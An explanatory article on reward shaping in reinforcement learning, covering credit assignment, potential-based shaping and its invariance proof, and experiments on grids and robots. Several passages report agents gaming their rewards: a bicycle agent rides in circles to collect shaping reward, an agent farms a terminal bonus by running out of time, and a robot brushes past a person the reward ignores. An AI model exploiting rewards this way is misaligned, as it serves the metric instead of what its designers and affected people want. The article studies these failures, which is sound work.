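# Reward shaping for faster learning, and its limits when the wanted behaviour is only partly specified

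## What is reward shaping, and what does it take as given?

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a software agent learns by trial and error, without anyone supplying the correct action. The agent receives a number, the reward, that depends on how it is doing at its task. In reward shaping, the designer adds further rewards along the way so that the agent finds good behaviour in fewer attempts. Engineers use the technique in robotics, autonomous driving and game playing, mostly where the original reward comes too late or too rarely for an agent to learn much from it.

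### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

At each time step the agent observes a state, a description of its present situation, and picks an action. The environment (everything outside the agent's direct control) then moves to a new state and produces a reward, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode.

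Training does not aim at the largest next reward. It aims at the largest return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, and in many problems later rewards count for less. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds about 0.39 to the return, and the same reward on the twelfth step adds about 0.31. Discounting therefore favours reaching the reward sooner, even if nothing in the reward itself depends on time. With γ = 1, a reward counts in full whenever it comes.

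The value function V(s) is the average return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Given Q for the best policy, an agent could act optimally without planning ahead, by taking the action with the largest Q in each state. Many learning algorithms estimate V or Q from experience, while others adjust the policy directly.

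Most of what follows uses one small example. A robot has to cross a building to a destination. It receives a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives, with no discounting. The direct route takes 10 steps, 2 of them very close to a person, for a return of −10. The wide route keeps its distance from the person but takes 12 steps, for a return of −12.

Suppose the first step commits the robot to one route or the other. Then Q at the start is −10 for the step onto the direct route and −12 for the step onto the wide one, V for the best policy is −10, and a fully trained robot takes the direct route. The gap of 2 reflects only the two extra steps. The robot's sensors may well detect the person, in which case the person's position is part of the state, but the reward does not depend on it.

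*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains that any performance measure ranks policies and so determines which count as best. A different measure will typically rank them differently, so even a perfect learning algorithm is only as good as the measure it optimises. Most people watching the robot would probably accept two extra steps for the sake of the person in the corridor. The reward ranks the two routes the other way, and more training only makes the robot follow that ranking more reliably.

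### Why a reward on arrival is hard to learn from

A sparse reward is zero except at rare events, such as reaching a destination. A dense reward is given on most steps, and is useful only if it differs between good and bad moves.

In one version of the delivery task, the robot receives a reward of +1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. An untrained robot picks its moves more or less at random. If it has four possible moves at each step and only one continues the direct route, it will complete all ten moves of that route about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). It is much more likely to arrive by a long detour. But until it first arrives, every trajectory earns zero, so the reward gives no indication of which trajectories were promising.

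Learning can remain slow even after the first arrival. Many algorithms update their estimate of each state's value using the estimate for the next state. In the simplest of these, the first trip along the direct route raises only the value of the last position before the destination, the second trip raises the value of the position before that, and the estimate for the starting position does not change until the tenth trip. Other algorithms credit every move of a successful trip at once, including pointless detours, and it takes many trips to average the detours out. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It gets worse as trips get longer. Knox and colleagues point out that much of what makes a drive good or bad, such as whether the car reached its destination, becomes known only at the end, and a drive can last for hours.

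The reward in the running example is −1 at every step, whether the robot moves towards the destination or away from it. A robot that wanders for 500 steps before reaching the destination by chance scores −500, which shows that the trip was bad but not which moves made it bad. A reward that looks dense because it comes at every step can therefore still give a learner too little information.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of shaping methods, distinguishes several defects that often occur together. A reward may be sparse, as when a robot arm receives one only after it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in place. It may be delayed, so that the agent cannot easily connect a good outcome with the actions that led to it. It may be coarse, scoring a whole trajectory rather than individual decisions; the −1 per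 step comes close to this in practice. All three defects slow learning. Bahrpeyma also lists rewards that are imperfect proxies, which only partly match what the designer wants, such as a reward function fitted to people's preferences. A proxy can slow learning too, but its particular danger is that the agent may learn it well and behave badly as a result.

An experiment in *ARMS* (2026), a paper on groups of agents that learn together, isolates the effect of delaying reward. It took tasks with a dense reward, summed that reward over stretches of 1, 10, 20 or 30 steps, and released each sum only at the end of its stretch. This changed the timing of the reward but not the total. MAPPO, a common learning algorithm for several agents, stayed fairly competitive with the paper's own shaping method at 10 steps and did worse as the stretches grew longer. The paper promotes a rival to plain MAPPO,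 so I would not rely on the size of the gap, but MAPPO's decline with longer delays is what the argument about credit assignment predicts.

Sparse rewards are still popular. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) cites ten recent robotics works that rely on outcome rewards alone. These rewards are attractive because anyone can check the outcome, such as whether a parcel arrived.

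### Shaping in animals and in algorithms

The word "shaping" comes from animal training, where psychologists use it to mean reinforcing successive approximations to a target behaviour. The paper *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* traces its first use to "How to Teach Animals", an article by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner had studied the principle in the 1930s, but according to *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004), he first shaped a response by hand in 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill. He and his colleagues wanted to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. When no swipe came for them to reward, they began rewarding anything faintly like one, at first perhaps just a look at the ball. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball against the walls of its box.

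In the university lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. If the owner rewards the dog only for bringing the slippers, the dog may never earn a reward. Instead, the owner rewards the dog first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them.

The trainer in these stories keeps changing the rule, and yesterday's achievement stops earning anything. Parr doubts that such constant adjustment is practical, or even desirable, with robots. Reward shaping in its classical form is plainer. The designer writes one extra function before training begins and adds it to the reward:

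R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′)

Here s is the current state, a the action and s′ the state that follows. R is the task reward, which is meant to measure whether the agent achieves the stated goal. F is the shaping reward, which is meant to guide learning. The agent trains on their sum, the shaped reward R′. For the delivery robot, F might be +0.5 for a step that brings it nearer to the destination and −0.5 for a step that takes it further away, so even its first random move produces some information about direction. Bahrpeyma's review mostly covers newer methods that revise F during training, which brings them closer to Skinner's practice, but it reserves the term "reward shaping" for methods that add to the task reward rather than replace it.

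Researchers often recommend shaping for the sake of "efficiency", by which they mean sample efficiency, or how little experience an agent needs in order to learn. This is easy to confuse with how quickly the trained robot delivers, especially in this task, where the task reward R counts steps. Suppose one robot masters the direct route after 300 practice trips and another needs 5,000. The first is far more sample-efficient, yet both now deliver in 10 steps. A third robot that settles on the wide route after 100 trips is the most sample-efficient of the three but the slowest to deliver. Delivery speed is a property of the trained policy, and R rewards policies that take fewer steps, whereas F is only supposed to make training faster.

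### What the designer wants, and what the reward measures

The intended behaviour is everything that the designer and the people affected want from the agent, whether or not anyone has written it down. It does not appear in the formula for R or F. For the delivery robot, it includes arriving promptly, surely also not brushing past people, and probably much else that nobody would think of until the robot did the opposite. The task reward measures only promptness, through the number of steps. When a task reward covers only some of the wanted properties, as here, the behaviour is partly specified.

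Reward shaping takes as given a reward function R that is meant to represent the intended behaviour. In Bahrpeyma's account, the agent trains on R + F, where F is the shaping reward, and the experimenter evaluates it on R alone. The shaped problem keeps the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor as the original, and only the reward differs. Shaping theory concerns whether a policy that is best under R + F is also best under R, and whether the agent can find it more easily. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gave a condition that guarantees the same best policies, a property known as policy invariance. All of this treats R as the standard of success, and shaping theory provides no way to question whether R was a good standard to begin with.

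In the example of the robot with two routes, a flawless shaping reward would lead the robot to the direct route after very little practice. The experimenter would record a return of −10, the highest possible, and could fairly report a success. But the robot would also pass close to the person on 2 of its 10 steps, and it would have learned to do so sooner than a robot trained without shaping.

Knox and colleagues observe that treatments of reinforcement learning often assume a reward function that is given and fixed. They count just four paragraphs in the standard textbook on how to design one when no measure of performance is known in advance. They find the same advice in Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence and Sutton and Barto's on reinforcement learning, which is that designers should reward the outcomes they want and leave out their ideas about how to achieve them.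 For example, a chess program should receive reward for winning. If it also receives reward for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Sutton and Barto add that a designer who knows something about good play should put that knowledge into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates.

Although F consists entirely of hints about method, shaping can be reconciled with this advice because F isn't meant to measure success. This holds only while the designer keeps F separate from the reward function that does measure it, so Knox and colleagues recommend defining the two separately and reporting the return under each. They concede that the boundary is not always clear in tasks such as driving, where the designer isn't given a true objective.

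Under the textbook rule, "keep a metre away from people" belongs in R because it concerns an outcome people want. The person in the corridor might otherwise be alarmed or hurt, which is an outcome even if that person has no interest in the parcel. Keeping clear doesn't help the robot arrive, and it adds two steps to the route. A designer might still put the instruction in F, with the bonus for getting nearer to the destination, because it sounds like advice about method. That would class something people want as a learning aid, and an experimenter who scored the trained robot on R alone would not notice whether it kept its distance.

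## How does shaping make learning faster?

A shaping reward can help an agent by steering exploration towards promising states and by giving feedback on each move as soon as the agent makes it. These effects usually occur together, but some methods produce only one of them.

### Reaching the goal the first time

For example, a robot might have to travel down a corridor of 20 steps, with a wall at the start and the destination at the far end. It can move forward or back, except at the wall, where it can only move forward. It receives a reward of +1 when it arrives and 0 otherwise. Until it first arrives, it has no reason to prefer either direction, so this example assumes it picks at random.

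From the wall, the robot needs 1 step to reach position 1. From there, it steps forward to position 2 half the time. The other half, it steps back to the wall and has to return to position 1 before trying again, so getting from position 1 to position 2 takes 3 steps on average. The same reasoning gives 5 steps for the next position, then 7, and so on. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so the robot takes n² steps on average to reach position n for the first time, or 400 steps when n = 20. Doubling the length of the corridor quadruples the average number of steps.

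With a shaping reward of +0.5 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back, a trained robot walks the corridor in 20 steps. Its first trip takes longer because it still has to find out which move earns the bonus. If it learns about each position separately and always takes the move that looks best so far, it will guess wrong at about half of the 19 positions where it has a choice. Each wrong guess adds two steps, so the first arrival takes about 39 steps on average instead of 400.

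### Judging each move when it happens

Once the robot without the shaping reward has reached the far end of the corridor, it still faces the credit assignment problem. With the simplest learning algorithms, its estimate for the starting position does not change until the 20th trip. With the shaping reward, the robot can raise its estimate for a forward move as soon as it has made that move, without waiting for the reward at the far end to change the estimates back along the corridor.

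*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) separates this effect from exploration, using a chain of states that extends on both sides of the start, with the goal on one side. The agent builds its own shaping reward from experience, so it has nothing to build from until it first reaches the goal, and shaping doesn't help it get there. After that first success, the shaping reward solves credit assignment and yields the best policy immediately.

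To find the goal, the agent needs an exploration bonus, an extra reward for trying actions it has rarely tried. Without shaping or the bonus, the expected learning cost is at least 2^(n₁) − 1, which is over a million when n₁ is 20. With the bonus alone, it is n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2), or 840 if there are 20 states on each side. With both, it is at most n₁ + n₂ + 2, or 42. A hand-written shaping reward, like the one in the corridor, can partly replace the bonus because the designer already knows where the goal is.

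### A potential acts like a set of starting values

Most of the theory concerns shaping rewards of one particular form. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. The shaping reward is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The corridor's shaping reward has this form, with no discounting and Φ equal to minus half the number of steps still to go. Each step forward raises the potential by 0.5, and each step back lowers it by 0.5. Shaping of this form is popular mainly because it doesn't change which policies are best.

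Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a fixed potential does nothing that a good choice of starting values could not do. The proof compares two agents that use Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values and corrects one entry after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, α is the learning rate, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state. The first agent starts with every Q-value at zero and receives the shaping reward. The second receives no shaping reward, but its Q-values in each state s start at Φ(s).

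Suppose both agents are 15 steps from the destination, with α = 1, and try a forward move for the first time. The first agent raises its Q-value from 0 to 0.5 because it receives a shaping reward of 0.5. The second agent's Q-values started at −7.5 here and −7 in the next state, so it also raises its Q-value by 0.5, from −7.5 to −7.

In general, if the second agent's Q-values exceed the first's by Φ(s) in every state, the next state adds γΦ(s′) to the second agent's correction and the current state subtracts Φ(s). These terms sum to F, the first agent's shaping reward, so both agents make the same correction. The gap between their tables therefore stays at Φ(s), and the same argument applies to the next move.

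The agents also choose actions in the same way. Their tables differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the difference doesn't affect any rule that depends only on how the actions' values differ from each other. Wiewiora points out that almost all rules in use are of this kind, including taking the action with the highest estimated value, doing so except for an occasional random move (ε-greedy), and choosing each action with probability proportional to an exponential of its value. The result extends to several related algorithms.

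The potential of the current state is the same for every action, so it cannot guide the agent's choice on the first visit. Once the agent has tried a move, the potential of the resulting state enters that move's Q-value and can guide later choices. This is why the robot in the corridor still had to guess once at each position.

For problems with a manageable list of states, Wiewiora therefore advises setting the starting Q-values and leaving the reward unchanged. Shaping may keep an advantage in continuous problems, where a designer can easily write down a potential but may have no way to give the agent matching starting values.

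The equivalence also means that shaping carries the risks of bad starting values, since a potential can effectively raise or lower them. If the values start below the true ones, the agent may keep repeating the first tolerable move it finds, and may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal. If they start above the true ones, trying a move lowers its estimated value, so the agent turns to moves it hasn't tried. The time then grows only polynomially, provided that moves have predictable results.

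### The ideal potential

Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using an approximation of V*, the value function of the best policy, as the potential Φ. According to lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, potential-based shaping subtracts Φ(s) from every Q-value in state s. The best action in a state has Q-value V*(s), so if Φ = V*, its shaped Q-value is zero and every worse action has a negative one.

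In the building with two routes, V* at the start is −10. The first step of the direct route has a reward of −1 and leaves 9 steps to go, so its shaped reward is −1 + (−9) − (−10) = 0. The first step of the wide route also has a reward of −1 but leaves 11 steps, so its shaped reward is −1 + (−11) − (−10) = −2. The robot no longer has to look ahead, because the full penalty for taking the longer route appears at the first step.

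The speed-up is easiest to see in value iteration, a planning method that repeatedly recomputes the value of every state from the values of its neighbours. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), value iteration starting from zero finishes after one round if the potential is V*, the optimal value function. Shaping can also let a learning agent give less weight to later rewards with little loss. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, by Jeon, Heim and colleagues, describes earlier work in which experimenters trained directly on hardware with a discount factor of zero, so that only the immediate reward counted. They had to raise the discount factor when their estimate of the value function was too inaccurate.

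But anyone who knows V* has already solved the problem. In practice the designer has to guess V*, which raises the question of how good the guess must be.

The original experiments used a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent could attempt to move in four directions. An attempt succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise sent the agent in a random direction, and every step cost 1, with no discounting. The Manhattan distance to the goal is the number of squares along the rows plus the number along the columns. An attempt to move towards the goal gains about 0.8 of a square on average, so a reasonable estimate of V* is

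Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance to the goal) / 0.8

For example, an agent 8 squares from the goal has a potential of −10. Away from the edges of the grid, an attempted move towards the goal raises this potential by 1 on average. This cancels the −1 reward for the step, so the shaped reward is about zero, as expected from the theory of V*. An attempted move away from the goal gives a shaped reward of about −2.

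The experiments compared learning without shaping, with Φ₀, and with 0.5Φ₀. The half-strength potential badly underestimates the distance to the goal, but a move towards the goal still gets a higher shaped reward (about −0.5) than a move away (about −1.5). Shaping sped up learning in these trials, which suggests that a rough idea of distance is often enough.

A second grid had four numbered flags that the agent had to collect in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals already reached and t is an estimate of the steps needed to finish the task from the start. It rises from −0.9t at the start to −0.1t once the agent has all four flags. The formula is crude, because it treats the five legs as equally long and the agent as always halfway along one of them. But a designer can write it down without solving the task.

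### Why even the ideal potential can fail

Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed this in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, using a 25×25 grid that the agent had to cross from one corner to the other. They used V* as the potential and varied only the starting Q-values. When these were zero, the agent improved quickly but took much longer to settle. When they were 1 or −1, it failed to converge within 100,000 training steps.

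With V* as the potential, the best move has a value of zero and the others have negative values. If every Q-value starts at 1, even the best move turns out worse than its initial estimate, so the agent has to try every move, possibly several times. If they start at −1, a poor move tried early may look better than untried moves, so the agent repeats it. If they start at zero, the agent can't distinguish a best move it has found from an untried one. Starting slightly below zero fixed this, because a best move then stood out after one try.

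The general condition comes from the first update of a Q-value. If all Q-values start at Q₀, a move that earns the shaped reward R′ raises its own Q-value when R′ + γQ₀ is greater than Q₀, in other words when

R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀

A helpful shaping reward puts good moves above this threshold and bad ones below it. Setting the starting values of a neural network is awkward, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. They add the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except those that end the episode. This adds exactly b to the reward for every ordinary step without changing how the potential ranks those states. If an ordinary step earns the task reward r, b should be (1 − γ)Q₀ − r. A move's Q-value then rises on the first update whenever its original shaping reward is positive.

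Grid tests used a potential based on distance, a reward only at the goal, and starting values of −1, 0 and 1. The agent reached the best policy within 250,000 steps only when the shift in the potential matched the starting values. This is surprising because the potential already described the way to the goal perfectly.

The remedy was less reliable with a reward of −1 per step. For γ = 0.95 and starting values of zero, b is 1 and the potential of every ordinary state drops by 20. But a state that ends the episode must keep a potential of zero, so any move that ends the episode earns a bonus of about 20, whether or not the agent has reached the goal. The tests stopped episodes after 250 steps and treated this as an ending, so running out of time earned the bonus too. In some runs the agent learned very quickly, while in others it got stuck returning to the place where it had last run out of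 time.

The shift also mattered with neural networks. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, each step gives a reward of −1, and the potential increased with speed. The agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and it did best with 1, the value predicted by the theory. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, shaping helped with shifts of zero or less, and larger shifts made the agent almost useless.

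Shaping can also penalise good moves when the potential changes only slightly from one step to the next. In a corridor of 100 steps where the potential climbs evenly from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.95, a step forward from the halfway point earns 0.95 × 0.51 − 0.50 = −0.0155. The reward is negative because the discount takes away 5% of the potential, while the step adds only 0.01. Every forward step after the 20th carries a penalty. A step back carries a larger one, so forward still ranks above back, but an agent that starts with Q-values of zero will lower its estimate of each good move and try other actions instead.

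Making all the potentials negative reverses the error, so small steps in the wrong direction earn a bonus. No continuous potential can avoid both mistakes, because the discount always outweighs a small enough change. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially. If the potential is also shifted correctly, the smallest improvement that earns a bonus is the same in every state. With their base of 32 and γ = 0.95, the original potential must rise by about 0.015 per step to earn one. The 100-step corridor would still fall short, so it would need a larger base.

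### How much exploration can a good guess save?

As Bahrpeyma notes, established theory guarantees that a fixed potential is safe. That guarantee does not mean the potential will save time. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) tried to prove such a saving. They start from UCBVI, an algorithm that explores systematically by adding a bonus to actions it has seldom tried, and give it a rough estimate of V*, written Ṽ. They assume that V* is never more than β times Ṽ, where β is at least 1. The closer β can be to 1, the better the estimate.

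The modified algorithm scales the exploration bonus by the estimate Ṽ, so the agent explores unpromising states less. It also caps the value it assigns to each state at βṼ. If an action leads to a state whose cap is below what the agent could get elsewhere, the agent soon stops taking that action and stops visiting states it could reach only through such actions. In a maze with the start in the middle, a good estimate can remove half the maze from the search.

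Their theorem bounds the regret, the total amount by which the agent's returns fall short of the best possible over T attempts. The main term grows with

√(number of states not ruled out × number of actions × T)

instead of counting every state. If the estimate rules out half the states, this term allows the agent to reach a given average shortfall in half as many attempts.

Simulations supported this account. In a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and one side is irrelevant, the estimate brought a large gain. In a single corridor the gain was much smaller, because a systematic explorer has only one direction to go. Most of the drop from 400 steps to 20 comes from comparing shaping with aimless wandering, and an agent that kept track of where it had been would also take far fewer than 400 steps.

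The theorem uses Ṽ in bonuses and ceilings, never as a difference of potentials, so it doesn't quite cover reward shaping as engineers practise it. The simulations also produced Ṽ by distorting the true V*, which nobody has in a new task. Setting β to 1.2 or 1.5 made little difference to the results, but very large values slowed learning, particularly in corridors with few ways to the goal.

*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) still found little theory specifying the gains from shaping. Later work has mostly focused on where the estimate should come from. *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (Halconruy, 2025) studies how to learn a sufficiently accurate estimate in a principled way, instead of assuming that someone supplies it in advance. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) builds the shaping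 function from recorded behaviour in which hidden factors may have influenced both the actions and their results, and proves a regret bound for the agent that uses it.

### A running robot

Most of these results come from grids, but in 2023 Jeon and colleagues tested potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid robot with ten controlled joints, which had to run at commanded speeds and turning rates. They compared a baseline reward with two ways of adding the same three hints: keep the body upright, keep it about 0.6 metres high, and keep the legs symmetrical. The robot received a bonus at every moment it satisfied a hint in the direct form, and for getting closer to satisfying it in the potential-based form.

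After ten runs of each version, Jeon and colleagues found only a marginal gain in learning speed. All three versions reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training. The potential-based version finished slightly ahead and was more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.946, against 1.905 for the direct form and 2.025 for the baseline. One likely reason for the small gain is that the baseline reward already scored the robot's speed and turning at every step, so there was little delay in the reward left to shorten.

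The larger benefit was easier tuning. When the experimenters varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its normal value, the potential-based version tolerated the changes far better than the direct bonus. With a heavy direct bonus, the robot learned to follow the hint at the expense of running well, especially when the hint was to stay upright, since a runner's body naturally sways and leans into turns. This tolerance doesn't show up on a learning curve, but it may well be worth more than a faster training run to an engineer who would otherwise spend days adjusting weights.

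Discounting caused the same problem for the robot's potentials as it did in the 100-step corridor. Jeon and colleagues found that discounting the potential made training unstable, so they set γ to 1 in the shaping reward and kept the learning algorithm's own discount factor at 0.99. Training became faster and more stable, but the strict guarantee that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged no longer held.

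### Potentials that nobody writes by hand

A designer can compute a potential instead of guessing one. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping agents within safety rules, tests an automated form of potential-based shaping designed for reward machines, which describe a task as stages and the events that lead from one to the next. In a grid-world test, this shaping made learning slightly less stable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. A cycle-based method, which derives its potential from shortest-path lengths in a similar description of the task, produced more stable learning and a better policy. An automatically computed potential can therefore be worse than none, at least within a limited amount of training.

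The potential can also come from a vision-language model, an AI system that takes both images and text as input. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) gave one a short description of a goal, such as opening a drawer, and pairs of images from a robot arm's attempts. The model chose the image in each pair that looked closer to the goal. A second, smaller model learned from these choices to score each image, and the score became the potential. Müller and Kudenko capped the potential at 0.9, below the reward of 1 for success, so that the robot would still gain by reaching the goal.

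The potential changed as new comparisons came in, so it no longer amounted to a fixed set of starting values. After each change, the method recalculated the shaping rewards stored from earlier attempts. It used vision-language models of 8 and 16 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. The method therefore reduced how much the robot had to practise but required extra computation.

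The experiments covered four tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and three in a simulated kitchen. Accuracy is the share of comparisons the vision-language model got right, excluding those where it expressed no preference. Always choosing the same position in each pair would score 49.5%.

| Task | Accuracy of comparisons | Learning compared with the sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
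| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster, and faster than a hand-designed dense reward |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better |
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster, but less reliably than in the first two tasks |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Faster, but less reliably than in the first two tasks |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Faster, but less reliably than in the first two tasks |

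Each result averages only five training runs. With only the sparse reward and no potential, a few runs reached the goal by luck and then learned quickly, while many never reached it and earned nothing. The model used in Meta-World chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, whatever the images showed, so it is impressive that its choices helped at all.

Label accuracy does not predict the gain from one task to another, since the kitchen tasks had some of the most accurate labels but slower learning, though they also involve more complicated movements. To isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. On the door task, averaged over 20 runs, shaping sped up learning when at least 60% of the answers were right. Below 50%, the agent tended to do worse early in training than with the sparse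 reward alone. Even when every answer was wrong, it eventually overtook the agent without shaping, possibly because the misleading rewards still made it explore more.

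## When does a shaping term change which behaviour is best?

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It received reward on roughly half of each circle, as it got closer to the goal, and no penalty on the other half, so it could collect the same reward again on the next lap.

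The shaping reward had changed which behaviour was best. Circling earned a high return under the shaped reward, so more training would not have helped.

### What a lap is worth

Lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* use the example of a row of four positions with a goal at the end. The step into the goal earns 100, every other step earns −1, and there is no discounting. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal except the one that reaches it. Those forward steps now earn −1 + 3 = 2, while a step back still earns −1.

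A lap of two steps forward and two steps back earns 2 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 2. Going straight to the goal takes three ordinary steps and the final one, for a return of 106. An agent that never arrives exceeds this after 54 laps, when it has earned 108. A larger arrival bonus only raises the number of laps needed to exceed the direct route's return. The agent could also run laps first and then go to the goal for the 106, so one more lap always improves the return, and without a time limit no policy is best.

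Discounting can hide this fault. With γ = 0.99, repeating the lap forever is worth about 52 and going straight to the goal about 103, so the agent should go to the goal. With γ = 0.999, the values are about 500 and 106, so circling becomes the better choice. An engineer who raised the discount factor to make the agent more far-sighted could bring the circling back without changing the shaping reward.

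Whether circling is worthwhile also depends on the size of the bonus. If a step forward earns an extra b and a step back earns nothing extra, a pair of opposite steps earns b − 2, so circling increases the total reward only when b is above 2. A bonus of 0.5 would do no harm here, but if steps carry no penalty, as in a task with a reward only on arrival, circling increases the total reward for any positive b.

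The slides correct the reward by giving the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adding the change in potential to the reward for each step. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now earns −1 − 3 = −4. The lap earns 2 + 2 − 4 − 4 = −4, the same as without shaping.

### Why a difference of potentials is safe

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, extends this repair to every potential-based shaping reward, F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The same policies are best under R + F as under R, even if Φ is a very poor guess.

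One way to see why is to add up the shaping rewards along a trajectory that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to every state between the first and the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and all that remains of it is

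γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero if the trajectory goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. It is also zero if the episode ends in a state with zero potential. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every trajectory from a given start therefore has the same total, so shaping shifts the expected return of every policy from that start by the same amount.

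For example, if the delivery robot's potential is −10 at the start and 0 at the destination, shaping adds 10 to the return of both routes, raising them from −10 and −12 to 0 and −2. The direct route is still better by 2. Because this kind of shaping adds the same amount to every route from the start to the destination, it cannot make the robot favour a route for a property that the task reward leaves out.

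The proof in the slides works with action values instead of whole trajectories. For the best policy, these values satisfy the Bellman equation, which expresses each action's value through the values available in the next state:

Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

E stands for the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

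Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

Moving Φ(s′) inside the maximum is legitimate because it is the same for every a′. The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. Writing Q̂ for Q\* − Φ therefore gives

Q̂(s, a) = E[R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. When γ is below 1, it has only one bounded solution, so Q̂ must be the shaped problem's optimal action-value function. In any state s, Q̂ differs from Q\* by the same amount, Φ(s), for every action, so shaping doesn't change how the actions rank.

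The relation holds for any policy, not only the best one. A policy that falls 2 short of the best return under R also falls 2 short under R + F. This matters because training rarely produces an exactly optimal policy, and potential-based shaping doesn't change how far a policy is from optimal.

### In what sense is the form necessary?

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number or adding a difference of potentials does not change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change may make a worse policy best, unless the designer assumes more about the environment.

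Suppose two corridors lead from A to B, there is no discounting, and a shaping reward adds a total of 1 along the first corridor and 0 along the second. Potential-based shaping could not produce this difference, because it would add Φ(B) − Φ(A) along both. If the total task reward is 0.5 higher along the second corridor, the total with shaping is 0.5 higher along the first, so the agent learns to take the wrong corridor.

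The result concerns what could happen in some environment, but a designer usually has a particular one in mind. If the second corridor were better by 3, the same shaping reward would not change the best policy. The one-sided bonus of 0.5 in the row of four positions is harmless for the same reason. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that every non-trivial environment has safe shaping rewards that are not differences of potentials. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

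But checking that a particular bonus won't change which policy is best requires some knowledge of how much better that policy is than the alternatives, which is often what the agent is supposed to find out. A potential-based bonus doesn't need this check. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* attributes some well-known "bugs" in shaping procedures to rewards that were not potential-based.

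### How the guarantee fails in practice

Several common choices in training code break the theorem's idealised assumptions. Most of them leave an extra term when the sum of shaping rewards telescopes.

The most common case concerns the end of an episode. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) vanishes by itself only if the episode never ends. Otherwise the designer has to remove it, for example by giving the final state a potential of zero.

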